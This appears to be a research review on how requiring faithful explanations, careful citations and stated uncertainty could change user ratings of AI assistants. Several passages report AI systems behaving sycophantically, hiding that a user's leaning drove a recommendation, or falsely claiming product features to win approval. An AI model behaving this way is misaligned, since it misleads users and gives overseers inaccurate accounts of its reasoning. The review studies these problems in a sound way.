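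Some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI learned only from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. No participant remarked on this mismatch. Of the 23 people who commented on plausibility, ten called the explanations at least somewhat plausible and two called them implausible. Several others found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information.

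Bogus explanations had no clear effect on trust. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median trust score was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, but only 31 people completed that questionnaire. Seven of the 40 people who read the explanations switched to the AI's prediction at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who received none. A rough 95% interval for the effect of explanations on the share who switched runs from 25 percentage points lower to 10 higher, and Spillner and colleagues report no statistical differences. The group with explanations also happened to guess better before seeing any predictions, 70% correct against 63%, so its members had more reason to keep their first choice. No group received faithful explanations, so the study cannot show whether people would have preferred them.

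A **placebo explanation** looks like an explanation but carries no information about the answer. An example is "I recommend plan B because my analysis favoured it." Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations affected trust about as much as real ones did.

People do not always accept an empty statement, however. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, participants judged headline suggestions, including some where the assistant said only that it had thought carefully. Participants ranked these responses as less trustworthy than those with explanations, even explanations that the model had made up on instruction. Some cited the claim to have thought "long and deeply" as a reason for distrust. Participants seem to have preferred a specific reason, even a false one, to no reason at all.

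### Flaws that readers can see

The same participants ranked deliberately false explanations below ordinary ones, which is the best evidence here that people might reward faithfulness. The differences were well beyond chance but have several possible causes. Each style came from a separate request to the model, so the headlines could differ as well as the explanations. The researchers counted the words these headlines shared with real ones and found few significant differences, but this is a crude test of headline quality. Participants also ranked the responses only for trustworthiness, and might have ranked them differently if asked which was most helpful.

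That preference did not appear when participants scored each response alone. For every style of explanation, most participants agreed that the response made sense, that it helped them choose a headline and that they trusted the assistant, and the average score was close to four out of five. Scores this high leave little room for a better explanation to stand out, but that does not explain why the false explanations didn't score lower. Developers who collect a single score after each response might therefore miss a difference that users would notice in a direct comparison.

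Ratings of individual explanations do fall when the explanation contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of their 12 explanations for wrong answers. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. On average, people rated the justification at 5.13 when the explanation was inconsistent and 5.59 when it was consistent. They agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent, so the lower-rated explanations were associated with better decisions. However, the researchers had not planted the contradictions, which all came from three questions that may have differed from the others in other ways. Participants still rated the contradictory explanations far above answers with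 no explanation.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions with a step-by-step rationale that was either correct or contained an error the researchers had inserted. In one example, the assistant correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed rationale placed the city in California. Average trust in the response was 4.09 out of 5 with correct rationales and 3.81 with flawed ones. Participants accepted the answer 94% of the time with a correct rationale and 86% with a flawed one. Some commented that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary even when the answer seemed right.

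A faithful explanation can expose this kind of mismatch. If an assistant reaches a correct answer through a faulty step, a faithful explanation includes the fault, whereas a defence written afterwards can omit it. The developer could then see trust fall even though the answers were as good as before. But faithful explanations could also raise trust. Some of Sun's participants said they liked it when the assistant corrected itself, and others read the rationale to check whether the answer had left out any context. Such users might welcome being told that their own leaning had influenced a recommendation.

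There is no evidence yet that developers can protect ratings by hiding the explanation until the user asks for it. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the rationale with the answer, after a short delay, or only when they pressed a button. Average trust was 3.92, 3.91 and 4.03 respectively, and the differences were not significant. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in trust between showing the rationale on demand and at once runs from −0.3 to 0.5 points. Participants rated trust and confidence, but not helpfulness. Several asked for a short summary that they could expand, so the option may be worth testing.

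### Do plausible explanations tend to be faithful?

The evidence so far suggests that people reward explanations for being plausible. If plausible explanations also tended to be faithful, the trade-off might be small. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found some support for this tendency in six versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They tested three sizes of the model, each with and without additional training to follow instructions.

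To measure faithfulness, they used *activation patching*, which works on the model's internal calculations:

1. Run the model on a question and record its internal state at each word and each layer, or stage of processing.
2. Change a few words so that the answer should flip, and run it again.
3. During the second run, copy in one piece of the recorded state and measure how far this restores the original output.
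4. Repeat this for every word from the changed ones onwards and every layer, to make a map of which pieces matter.

They made one map for the answer, *A*, and one for the explanation, *E*. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity between them:

score = (*A* · *E*) / (|*A*| |*E*|)

The formula multiplies the matching entries of the two maps, adds up the results, and divides out the maps' overall sizes. A score of 1 means the same pieces mattered in the same proportions. On a task of spotting statements that defy common sense, scores ranged from −0.06 for the smallest version without the additional training to 0.51 for the largest version with it.

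Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the plausibility of each explanation using six questions, such as whether it was clear and sufficiently detailed. Models with higher plausibility scores also tended to have higher faithfulness scores on both tasks, and the relationship was stronger on the common-sense task. Yeo and colleagues advise caution because the sample included only six models. At that sample size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual level.

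The comparison is also between models. A larger, better-trained model may both write clearer explanations and score higher on faithfulness because it is more capable. The developer wants to know what happens when a single assistant's explanations become more faithful. The correlation could be positive across models even if users preferred each model's less faithful explanations.

An explanation can also score high without being faithful. The health-plan user's leaning could drive both the assistant's recommendation and an explanation that favours plan B. The two maps would then look alike and the score would be high, even if the explanation never mentioned her leaning. The result can also depend on the measure. On the common-sense task, an older measure that Yeo and colleagues included for comparison gave its highest score, 0.98, to the smallest instruction-trained version and 0.76 to the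 largest. They argue that the older measure is less reliable because it tests the model on unnatural inputs, but the disagreement between the measures makes it harder to conclude that more plausible models are more faithful.

The ratings came from GPT-4o, not from users. GPT-4o had reference explanations for comparison, and one of its six questions was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which it could not observe. Yeo and colleagues rely on earlier work that found strong agreement between human and model judgements. Even so, the study supports only the modest claim that training which makes a model more capable can improve both qualities together.

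### What the requirement is likely to do to ratings

Only one of the six studies, by Yeo and colleagues, measured faithfulness, and it did not have people rate the explanations. Four of the others varied the presence, form or correctness of an explanation, and Sharma's had the model lie on request. Any prediction about the requirement therefore relies on analogy and depends on how the requirement changes the text of the explanation.

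If the assistant meets the requirement by giving no explanation, its ratings would probably drop a lot. Kim's participants rated bare answers more than two points lower on a seven-point scale. Replacing a polished explanation with the raw reasoning trace is also likely to lower ratings, and it would not guarantee faithfulness. Arguments on both sides look more promising, because Palod's participants called them helpful more often than traces or summaries and accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown them. But they would still have to include the factors that influenced the answer.

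Ratings of single responses may hardly change if the faithful explanation is as clear and specific as the old one and contains nothing unwelcome, because users can rarely tell that the reasons are now the real ones. Ratings could rise if requiring faithfulness removes contradictions and false statements, since users notice some of these.

The main risk to ratings comes from explanations that give users a reason to doubt the answer, as when the assistant tells the health-plan user that her leaning influenced its recommendation. The closest comparisons are the drops of 0.28 points out of 5 for Sun's flawed rationales and 0.46 points out of 7 for Kim's contradictory ones. Both concern mistakes, and users may react differently to an admission like this one.

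Even if the effect on those responses is similar, the average across all responses will change much less. In the earlier example of 200 cases, the new version mentioned an influential factor in 60 cases instead of 30, so 15% of responses contained a new disclosure. If each of these were rated 0.28 points lower and nothing else changed, the average rating would fall by 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

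## Ratings of citations, stated uncertainty and disagreement

Because the requirement also covers factual claims, the assistant must cite more carefully and state uncertainty when its sources are inconclusive. It will probably also contradict users more often, since sources do not support everything users believe. Each of these changes could raise or lower ratings.

### Four search engines in 2023

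Some of the oldest and most striking evidence that users dislike careful citation comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). The researchers put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Crowd workers rated the *perceived utility* of each response, meaning how far they agreed, from one to five, that it was helpful and informative. They then checked the citations.

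| | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Citation precision is the share of a system's citations that support the claims they accompany. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest perceived utility, while YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest perceived utility. Across the four systems, the correlation between precision and perceived utility was −0.96.

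That looks like a very strong relationship, but it rests on four data points. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval for a correlation *r* by first converting it to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of data points. Here *z* is −1.95 and the standard error is 1, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from −3.91 to 0.01. This corresponds to a correlation between about −1.00 and +0.01, so the true relationship could be an almost perfect negative correlation or none at all.

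A correlation between averages also cannot show whether a given search engine got lower ratings for its better-cited responses. A developer changing a single assistant needs that comparison, and could make it with the individual ratings that Liu and colleagues released. The result also depends on the measure of citation quality. From the averages in the table, the correlation between recall and utility is only −0.53, and it is negative mostly because of YouChat. Among the other three systems, perplexity.ai had both the highest recall and the highest utility.

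Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. A search engine that copies sentences from a web page will have accurate citations, but the sentences may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was largely irrelevant. Bing Chat's wording was also the closest to its sources, averaging 44.1 on a 100-point measure of shared phrases, compared with 22.3 to 30.0 for the other search engines.

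If copying is the cause, the low ratings had little to do with the citations themselves. A developer who introduces the requirement should therefore check whether the assistant has started repeating its sources instead of answering. Better writing could fix that without making the citations less accurate.

### Voters who notice bad citations and voters who don't

Sites where people vote for one of two responses provide much larger samples. Miroyan and colleagues found that voters on Search Arena favoured irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as supporting ones. The coefficient for citations that contradicted the claims they were attached to was not significant. Some irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot, because the cited page covered a related subject or the response went slightly beyond the page's content.

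After controlling for the number of citations, voters tended to favour answers that cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow (coefficient 0.073) or social media (0.057), and to disfavour those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when the question concerns recent events. These effects are small, but a developer who limited an assistant to reference works might lose some votes for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

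*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern on a similar site for questions about scientific literature. In the initial phase, the voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim, so these voters tended to reject responses with bad citations.

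If the requirement removed one unit of irrelevant citations from the assistant's responses and changed nothing else, the new version would win 43% of votes against the old one, instead of 50%, according to the Search Arena coefficient. According to the SciArena coefficient, it would win 54%. The same improvement in groundedness could therefore lose votes from the general public but gain them from specialists. Both figures come from correlations, and a unit may not represent the same number of citations on the two sites.

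Expertise is the most obvious explanation. A researcher may recognise a cited paper and know that it does not support the claim, whereas a member of the public would have to open the link and read the page. Access to the sources probably matters less. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, note that SciArena's voters could consult the cited papers, but Search Arena's voters could also follow links. The researchers may also have had more reason to check the sources.

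Both teams added citation features to a Bradley-Terry model and used a language model to judge whether each citation supported its claim. But Zhao and colleagues combined irrelevant and contradictory citations, while Miroyan and colleagues separated them, which could account for part of the gap.

The sites also differed in ways unrelated to their voters. SciArena gave both assistants in a pair the same 30 passages from scientific papers and converted their responses to plain text. On Search Arena, each assistant did its own search, and a good search might have led to both a better answer and more citations, including some irrelevant ones. Voters could then have preferred the answer without caring about the extra citations. A researcher could separate these explanations by randomly assigning both experts and non-experts to see either the supporting passage beside each citation or only a link,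 but none of these studies did.

### More sources or more citations

Two analyses of votes from SciArena gave opposite results on whether voters prefer responses with more citations. Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient for the number of citations, 0.039, which would turn an even contest into about 51 to 49. Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the votes, leaving out ties and responses without citations. They found that when the difference in citation count between two responses rose by one standard deviation, the chance that voters chose the response with more citations fell by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3).

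Expertise and access cannot explain this disagreement, because the votes largely overlap. A more likely reason is that Hou and colleagues also accounted for *citation diversity*, which measures how evenly a response spreads its citations over different sources:

diversity = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of citations that go to source *i*. An explanation of the health-plan recommendation has a diversity of 0 if it cites only plan B's summary, four times, and a diversity of 2 if it cites four documents once each. Voters preferred more diverse citations by 1.8 points per standard deviation, but the interval of 0.1 to 3.5 barely excludes zero.

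Once the model includes diversity, the effect of citation count mainly reflects how often a response cites the same sources again. Voters may have found the repetition distracting. Hou and colleagues also controlled for the length of each response and for content that the other response lacked, and they let the effects vary by subject and by pair of assistants. Any of these choices could have contributed to the change of sign.

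A second dataset, ResearchQA, shows effects in the same direction. In 169 comparisons judged by 31 annotators at PhD level, one standard deviation more diversity raised a response's chance of being chosen by 11.7 points, and one standard deviation more citations lowered it by 6.5. This is weak confirmation, because the interval for the citation effect runs from −12.9 to −0.1 and all the responses came from the same two models. Visible mismatches between a response's citation numbers and its reference list also lowered its chance of being chosen, by 10.1 points per standard deviation.

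Hou and colleagues did not measure whether citations supported their claims, so their finding about citation count does not show that experts dislike grounded responses. It suggests that layout may matter when every claim needs a source. If three consecutive sentences draw on B's summary, the assistant could cite it once for all three, and each claim would still have support.

### Language models as substitutes for raters

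Language models react differently from people to citations, which limits their use as a cheaper way to estimate how a change in citations will affect people's ratings. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of responses to four open models, none of which could open the cited sources. On SciArena, the models favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation. Three of the four also preferred longer responses by 9 to 11 points, although people showed no clear preference for length. On ResearchQA, none of the models significantly penalised the mismatched references that people disliked.

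The researchers then altered only the reference list of one response in each ResearchQA pair, so they could measure the causal effect on the models' preferences. Making references implausible, with wrong publication years or scrambled words in titles, lowered the models' preference for that response by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses so that titles no longer matched their links lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, although this fault would prevent a user from checking a claim.

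Even the best model that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, chose the same response as the researcher only 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second researcher who judged the same pairs agreed with the first 82% of the time. A language model that checks citations well may therefore still predict users' ratings poorly.

### Admitting doubt

Suppose the health-plan user asks whether plan B requires a referral to see a specialist, and B's summary doesn't mention referrals. The old version might produce a guess, but the new one has to state that the summary doesn't give the answer. Users could find that less helpful, but it could also stop them from acting on a wrong answer.

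The effect seems to depend on whether the assistant expresses doubt about the right answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a puzzle. A person could see a target pattern and told an AI which pieces to place, but could not see the pieces the AI had to choose from, so a description such as "the pink piece" might fit several. The researchers showed 210 people, in five groups of 41 to 43, recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Participants judged whether the AI had picked the intended piece and chose whether to accept it.

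One group read the AI's original messages. A second also read a precise description of the piece that the AI had placed. Two more groups read the same description, with an expression of doubt added to some messages. For one, the researchers used the known answers to add doubt to messages about roughly half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they added it wherever GPT-4.1's own estimates, collected separately, showed a lot of uncertainty. The fifth group saw the original messages and the puzzle board.

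| What participants saw | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With description | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With description and well-placed hedges | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With description and hedges from the AI's estimates | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

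With only the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Adding the description and well-placed hedges more than halved acceptance of wrong moves and had little effect on acceptance of right ones. About half of that improvement came from the description alone. Adding the hedges lowered acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 more points, but the evidence for this further drop is modest (p = 0.049).

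Hedges based on the AI's own estimates helped less. They appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. About 64% of all moves were wrong, compared with 69% of the hedged ones, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. For the 13 right moves, 49% of participants who saw the hedge accepted the move, compared with 87% of those who saw the same description without it. Poelitz and colleagues did not test this drop separately. Across all right moves, the drop was 18.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

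The two kinds of hedge made the AI sound almost equally unsure, so participants could not easily use its tone to tell useful warnings from useless ones. If people rate an assistant lower because it sounds unsure, both kinds could lower its ratings by the same amount, although only well-placed hedges clearly helped people decide. Helpfulness was not among the study's main measures, so the size of that drop cannot be estimated from its results. Poelitz and colleagues also cite *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment in which hedges of that form made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them.

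A misplaced hedge would probably do more harm in an assistant that is usually right. In the puzzle study, we can count a good decision as accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one. People made good decisions about 56% of the time with descriptions alone and 54% when the researchers added hedges from the AI's estimates. If the same acceptance rates applied to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 75% and 59%. This is only an illustration, because people may react differently to a hedge from an assistant they have learned to trust. Also, some people who did not accept a right move asked the AI to verify it, which does less harm than rejecting it.

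The developer therefore needs to check where hedges appear as well as how many there are. An assistant's confidence can match its accuracy on average without showing which answers are wrong. Across a larger set of 554 moves, GPT-4.1 gave the pieces it placed an average probability of 55% and was right 53% of the time. But in the moves Poelitz and colleagues used for the human study, right moves did not tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones.

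A simple test is to ask the assistant questions with known answers and compare the error rates of hedged and unhedged responses. Suppose it hedges on 100 of 500 answers. If 40 of those and 20 of the other 400 are wrong, the error rate is 40% with a hedge and 5% without one, so users have good reason to heed the hedges. If the error rate is 12% in both groups, users learn nothing from the hedges, which may still lower ratings.

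GPT-4.1 and its successors also rarely expressed uncertainty in this task without being prompted. When instructed to place a piece, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5 16.7% and GPT-5.5 6.2%. Developers who want an assistant to ask about ambiguous requests may have to instruct or train it to do so, which will change how users experience the whole conversation.

### Contradicting the user

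Language models often agree with users and flatter them, even when criticism would be more useful. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. The health-plan assistant was sycophantic when it recommended plan B because the user leaned towards it. If the requirement makes an assistant less sycophantic, ratings may fall for that reason alone.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about conflicts between people. Participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher, but the sycophantic advice made them more confident in their own position and less willing to repair the relationship, which many people would consider a worse outcome.

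In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared a baseline version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, with versions instructed to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. On survey questions, the baseline agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

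The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one version. In one study, 200 participants discussed three policy questions with their assigned version, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. In the other, 198 participants wrote two emails and revised them after getting its feedback. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline.

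The comparison with the baseline matters most to developers because an ordinary assistant is already fairly sycophantic. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline. Extra flattery may therefore do little to raise ratings, though agreeing less than users are used to may lower them. But with roughly 50 people per version in each study, a modest benefit from flattery could have gone undetected.

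The accuracy scores come from factual questions that participants never saw, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so the lower ratings don't show that participants disliked accuracy. Participants were reacting to an assistant that challenged them more. Naveed and Fain told that version to remain respectful, but also to point out problems in the user's reasoning and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change. The lower ratings could come from its tone, the disagreement itself or both, which a better experimental design could distinguish.

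The less popular version also produced no clear benefit for users. A language model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions. Participants changed their opinions at similar rates across versions, but those who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely than the baseline group to become less confident in their views. Lower confidence on a contested policy question could be good or bad.

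This evidence applies to the requirement only indirectly, because neither Cheng and colleagues nor Naveed and Fain varied how faithful the explanations were. A faithful explanation also need not contradict the user's opinion. For example, the new health-plan assistant contradicts only the user's likely assumption that its recommendation did not depend on her preference.

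## Choosing the rating and the smallest drop that matters

The studies so far asked people about helpfulness, trust, satisfaction and perceived utility, which may not rise and fall together. Before measuring how the requirement affects ratings, a developer should choose one rating as the main measure and decide how far it may fall. Once the results are known, it is tempting to pick the rating that fell least or set a limit that the observed drop meets.

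### Which question, and one response or two

"Was this response helpful?" is a sensible main question, although the answer will reflect the recommendation and the tone as well as the explanation. A second question about the explanation can help show what caused a change in ratings, but its wording matters. Palod and colleagues' question about how the model reached its answer evidently measured whether people felt they understood, since defences written by a different model scored highest.

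Emoji reactions are even harder to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, often at the end of a friendly conversation. Training a model to attract hearts made its tone more bubbly, and too much of this training produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" An assistant could therefore get fewer hearts for admitting that the user's leaning swayed its answer, even if it is just as useful.

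The developer must also decide whether people rate one response or compare two. Single ratings are closer to normal use, but they can miss differences that a comparison reveals, as Sharma and colleagues found with false explanations. Comparisons can also create a difference that users would not otherwise experience. If the health-plan user sees both explanations, she learns from the candid one what the old one left out, and may rate the old one lower as a result. Single ratings are therefore better for predicting what will happen after launch, while comparisons are better for learning which explanation users would choose if they knew about both.

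### When to ask

A rating collected straight after a response cannot reflect how the advice turned out. In an experiment in *RLHS* (2025), 200 people shopped with a chatbot's help for an item that met a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They had to ask the chatbot about the items' features because they could not see them. The researchers had trained one version of the chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their item met the requirement.

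| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Later rating (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

With about 100 people per version, a rough 95% interval for the difference in ratings is −0.2 to 0.3 points for the immediate ratings and 0.7 to 1.4 points in favour of the version trained with hindsight for the later ones. The researchers' examples suggest a reason. The version trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that an item had 8K resolution, whereas the other correctly stated that it did not. A developer who had collected only the immediate ratings would have seen no benefit from the more truthful chatbot.

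The researchers could reveal the outcome within minutes, but the health-plan user might need a year to find out whether plan B suits her. By then, her rating would also reflect her health and her insurer. A practical compromise is to ask everyone in the sample for a rating immediately, then ask a random subset again after they have acted on the advice.

### How voluntary feedback misleads

Ratings should come from the people who will use the assistant. Han and colleagues argue that trained annotators may not share everyday users' priorities, and the researchers who voted on SciArena penalised bad citations, whereas the general public did not. But most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who do may not be typical.

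Suppose 80% of an assistant's 10,000 users are satisfied. 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs up, and 5% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs down. The requirement makes the assistant admit its limits, which leaves everyone's satisfaction unchanged but prompts more of the dissatisfied users to click thumbs down. The last row shows a different outcome, in which satisfaction falls but dissatisfied users click thumbs down less often.

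| | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Thumbs up as a share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 of 8,000 satisfied | 100 of 2,000 dissatisfied | 44% |
| After, same satisfaction | 80 of 8,000 | 140 of 2,000 | 36% |
| After, lower satisfaction | 75 of 7,500 | 94 of 2,500 | 44% |

The share of thumbs up falls by eight points when nobody is less satisfied, and stays the same when 500 more people are dissatisfied.

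Statistical correction cannot solve this without outside information. The 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down in the first row would also appear if only 44% of users were satisfied and everyone clicked at the same 1.8% rate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested corrections on simulated feedback, using GPT-4's scores in place of true quality. The simple average of the feedback missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. Corrections that assumed little about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points. With reasonable prior assumptions about those rates, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points, which is still larger than many drops a developer would care about.

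The mix of people who leave ratings can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude and found that conversations with the potential to undermine users' judgement had become more common. They could not tell whether usage had changed or only the people leaving feedback. They suggest that as models make fewer basic errors, complaints about those errors may decline and other conversations may make up more of the feedback.

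Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions does not remove the problem, because the version can affect who answers. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) simulated a test with 10,000 users in which both versions satisfied people equally. The response rate was 15% for one version and 9% for the other, and response was related to satisfaction. Comparing the respondents showed a false gap of 7 points. Predicting the missing answers from users' characteristics corrected this almost exactly on average, but the typical error in a single test was still 6 points. With only imperfect measures of those characteristics, the typical error rose to 10 points.

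### Asking a random sample

A better approach is to choose users at random and ask them directly. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes how LinkedIn does this. The company divides its members into random groups and makes one group eligible for an in-app survey each week. A waiting period between surveys keeps members from being asked too often.

Random selection removes the bias in who gets the question, but not in who answers it. In a LinkedIn survey about a redesigned app, about 0.6% of those selected responded. Active job seekers in the US responded six times as often as other members, and their scores were 22 points higher on a scale from −100 to 100. Reweighting the answers to match the membership lowered the US score by about 6 points. LinkedIn could reweight because it knew who was looking for a job. A developer cannot reweight for something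 it hasn't recorded, such as how much users resent being told that their own leaning influenced the advice.

The developer should therefore report the response rate for each version and calculate how much the missing answers could matter. If a share *r* of those asked respond, and a share *s* of the respondents are satisfied, the share satisfied among everyone asked must lie between

*rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*)

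The lower bound assumes that all non-respondents are dissatisfied, and the upper bound assumes that they are all satisfied. If 80% of respondents are satisfied, a response rate of 90% gives bounds of 72% and 82%. A rate of 60% gives 48% and 88%, and LinkedIn's rate of 0.6% gives 0.5% and 99.9%. A survey of a few thousand users who are paid or reminded to answer is therefore better than a survey of millions that only a tiny fraction answer.

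Even with a 90% response rate, these bounds allow a difference between the two versions of up to 10 points in either direction. The developer can narrow them by stating in advance an assumed limit on the difference between non-respondents and respondents. Duan and colleagues give the bias from non-response as (1 − *r*) times that difference, where *r* is the response rate. If the difference is at most 10 points, a 90% response rate limits the bias to 1 point for each version and 2 points for the comparison.

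### How much of a drop to accept

The **margin** is the largest drop in ratings that the developer would accept. The next stage of the work tests whether the true drop is smaller. Clinical researchers use margins when a new treatment may be slightly less effective than the old one. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) defines the margin as the largest difference an investigator would accept in return for benefits such as lower cost or fewer side effects. The benefit of the requirement is more faithful and grounded explanations.

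A developer can base the margin on past launches. If the last major upgrade raised the share of satisfied users from 74% to 80%, a margin of 3 points would limit the loss to half of that gain. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image-generating models, similarly set its margin at half the improvement that a comparison method had achieved, but used a larger margin if random variation in the original model's scores was large. This keeps the margin from becoming unrealistically small, but it also permits a larger loss when the data are noisier. A developer with noisy ratings would do better to collect more of them.

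A developer can also set the margin using the link between ratings and later use. Han and colleagues found that when the thumbs-up ratio on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 5% higher. If 40% of users normally stay, a 10-point drop in the ratio would correspond to about 38.8% staying. A developer willing to let retention fall by half a percentage point would therefore set the margin at about 4.3 points. This link is a correlation, though. People who already like the assistant may both click thumbs up and come back, in which case lowering the ratio would drive away fewer users than the calculation implies.

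Linking ratings to task success would better reflect what users need, but the link can differ between assistants. In the shopping experiment, higher immediate ratings were associated with better purchases for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but there was no significant relationship for the one trained on immediate feedback.

Past launches and retention don't reflect what the requirement achieves, so the people responsible should also state how large a drop in ratings they would accept for it. If ordinary use resembled the earlier example of 200 test cases, 150 of every 1,000 responses would disclose an influence that the old version hid. A 3-point margin would allow 30 more dissatisfied users per 1,000. The organisation would be accepting one more dissatisfied user for every five who learn about a hidden influence. It may consider this acceptable for health insurance but not for film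 recommendations. It should also specify the minimum gain in faithfulness, because a 3-point loss would not be worthwhile if explanations barely improved.

The same margin can mean different things at different starting points. A 5-point drop from 80% satisfied increases the number of dissatisfied users by a quarter, whereas the same drop from 95% doubles it. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (2019) recommends that researchers specify in advance a margin for each level the control group might have. The developer could, for example, set a margin of 3 points if the old version scores about 80% and 1 point if it scores about 95%.

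### The smallest difference that users would care about

In medicine, the **minimal important difference** is the smallest change in a score that matters to patients. Researchers developed it because a change in a questionnaire score has no obvious meaning, as *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* explains. For an assistant, it would be the smallest drop in rated helpfulness that users care about. The margin is the largest drop the organisation will accept, so if it exceeds the minimal important difference, the organisation is knowingly accepting a loss that users would mind.

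The usual way to find the smallest drop that matters is to compare the score with an *anchor*, an outcome that is easier to interpret. *Clinical Relevance of Physical Function Outcomes in Cancer Cachexia* gives the example of whether patients can bathe without help. The difference in average score between those who can and those who cannot shows how large a meaningful difference is on the scale. The developer's anchor could be whether people had to ask another source the same question. If those who did rated the response 3.6 on average and those who did not rated it 4.0, a drop of 0.4 would be worth taking seriously.

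Good anchors are rare, as *Decay of Impact after Self-Management Education for People with Chronic Illnesses* notes. They must be easy to understand, clearly related to the score, and measured independently of it. Different anchors can give different results, so the developer should try more than one.

A common shortcut is the *standardised effect size*, which divides the drop by the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *Minimal important differences of EORTC QLQ-C30 for metastatic breast cancer patients* shows how these conventions can depart from estimates based on anchors. The figures are differences between groups, in points out of 100:

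| | Smallest important deterioration | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of life | 8 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Work and daily activities | 7 | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| Emotional functioning | 5 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

A limit of half a standard deviation would have allowed losses well above those considered important by the anchors. For overall quality of life, the smallest important improvement was 11 points and the smallest important deterioration was 8, so a developer should not assume that equal gains and losses matter equally.

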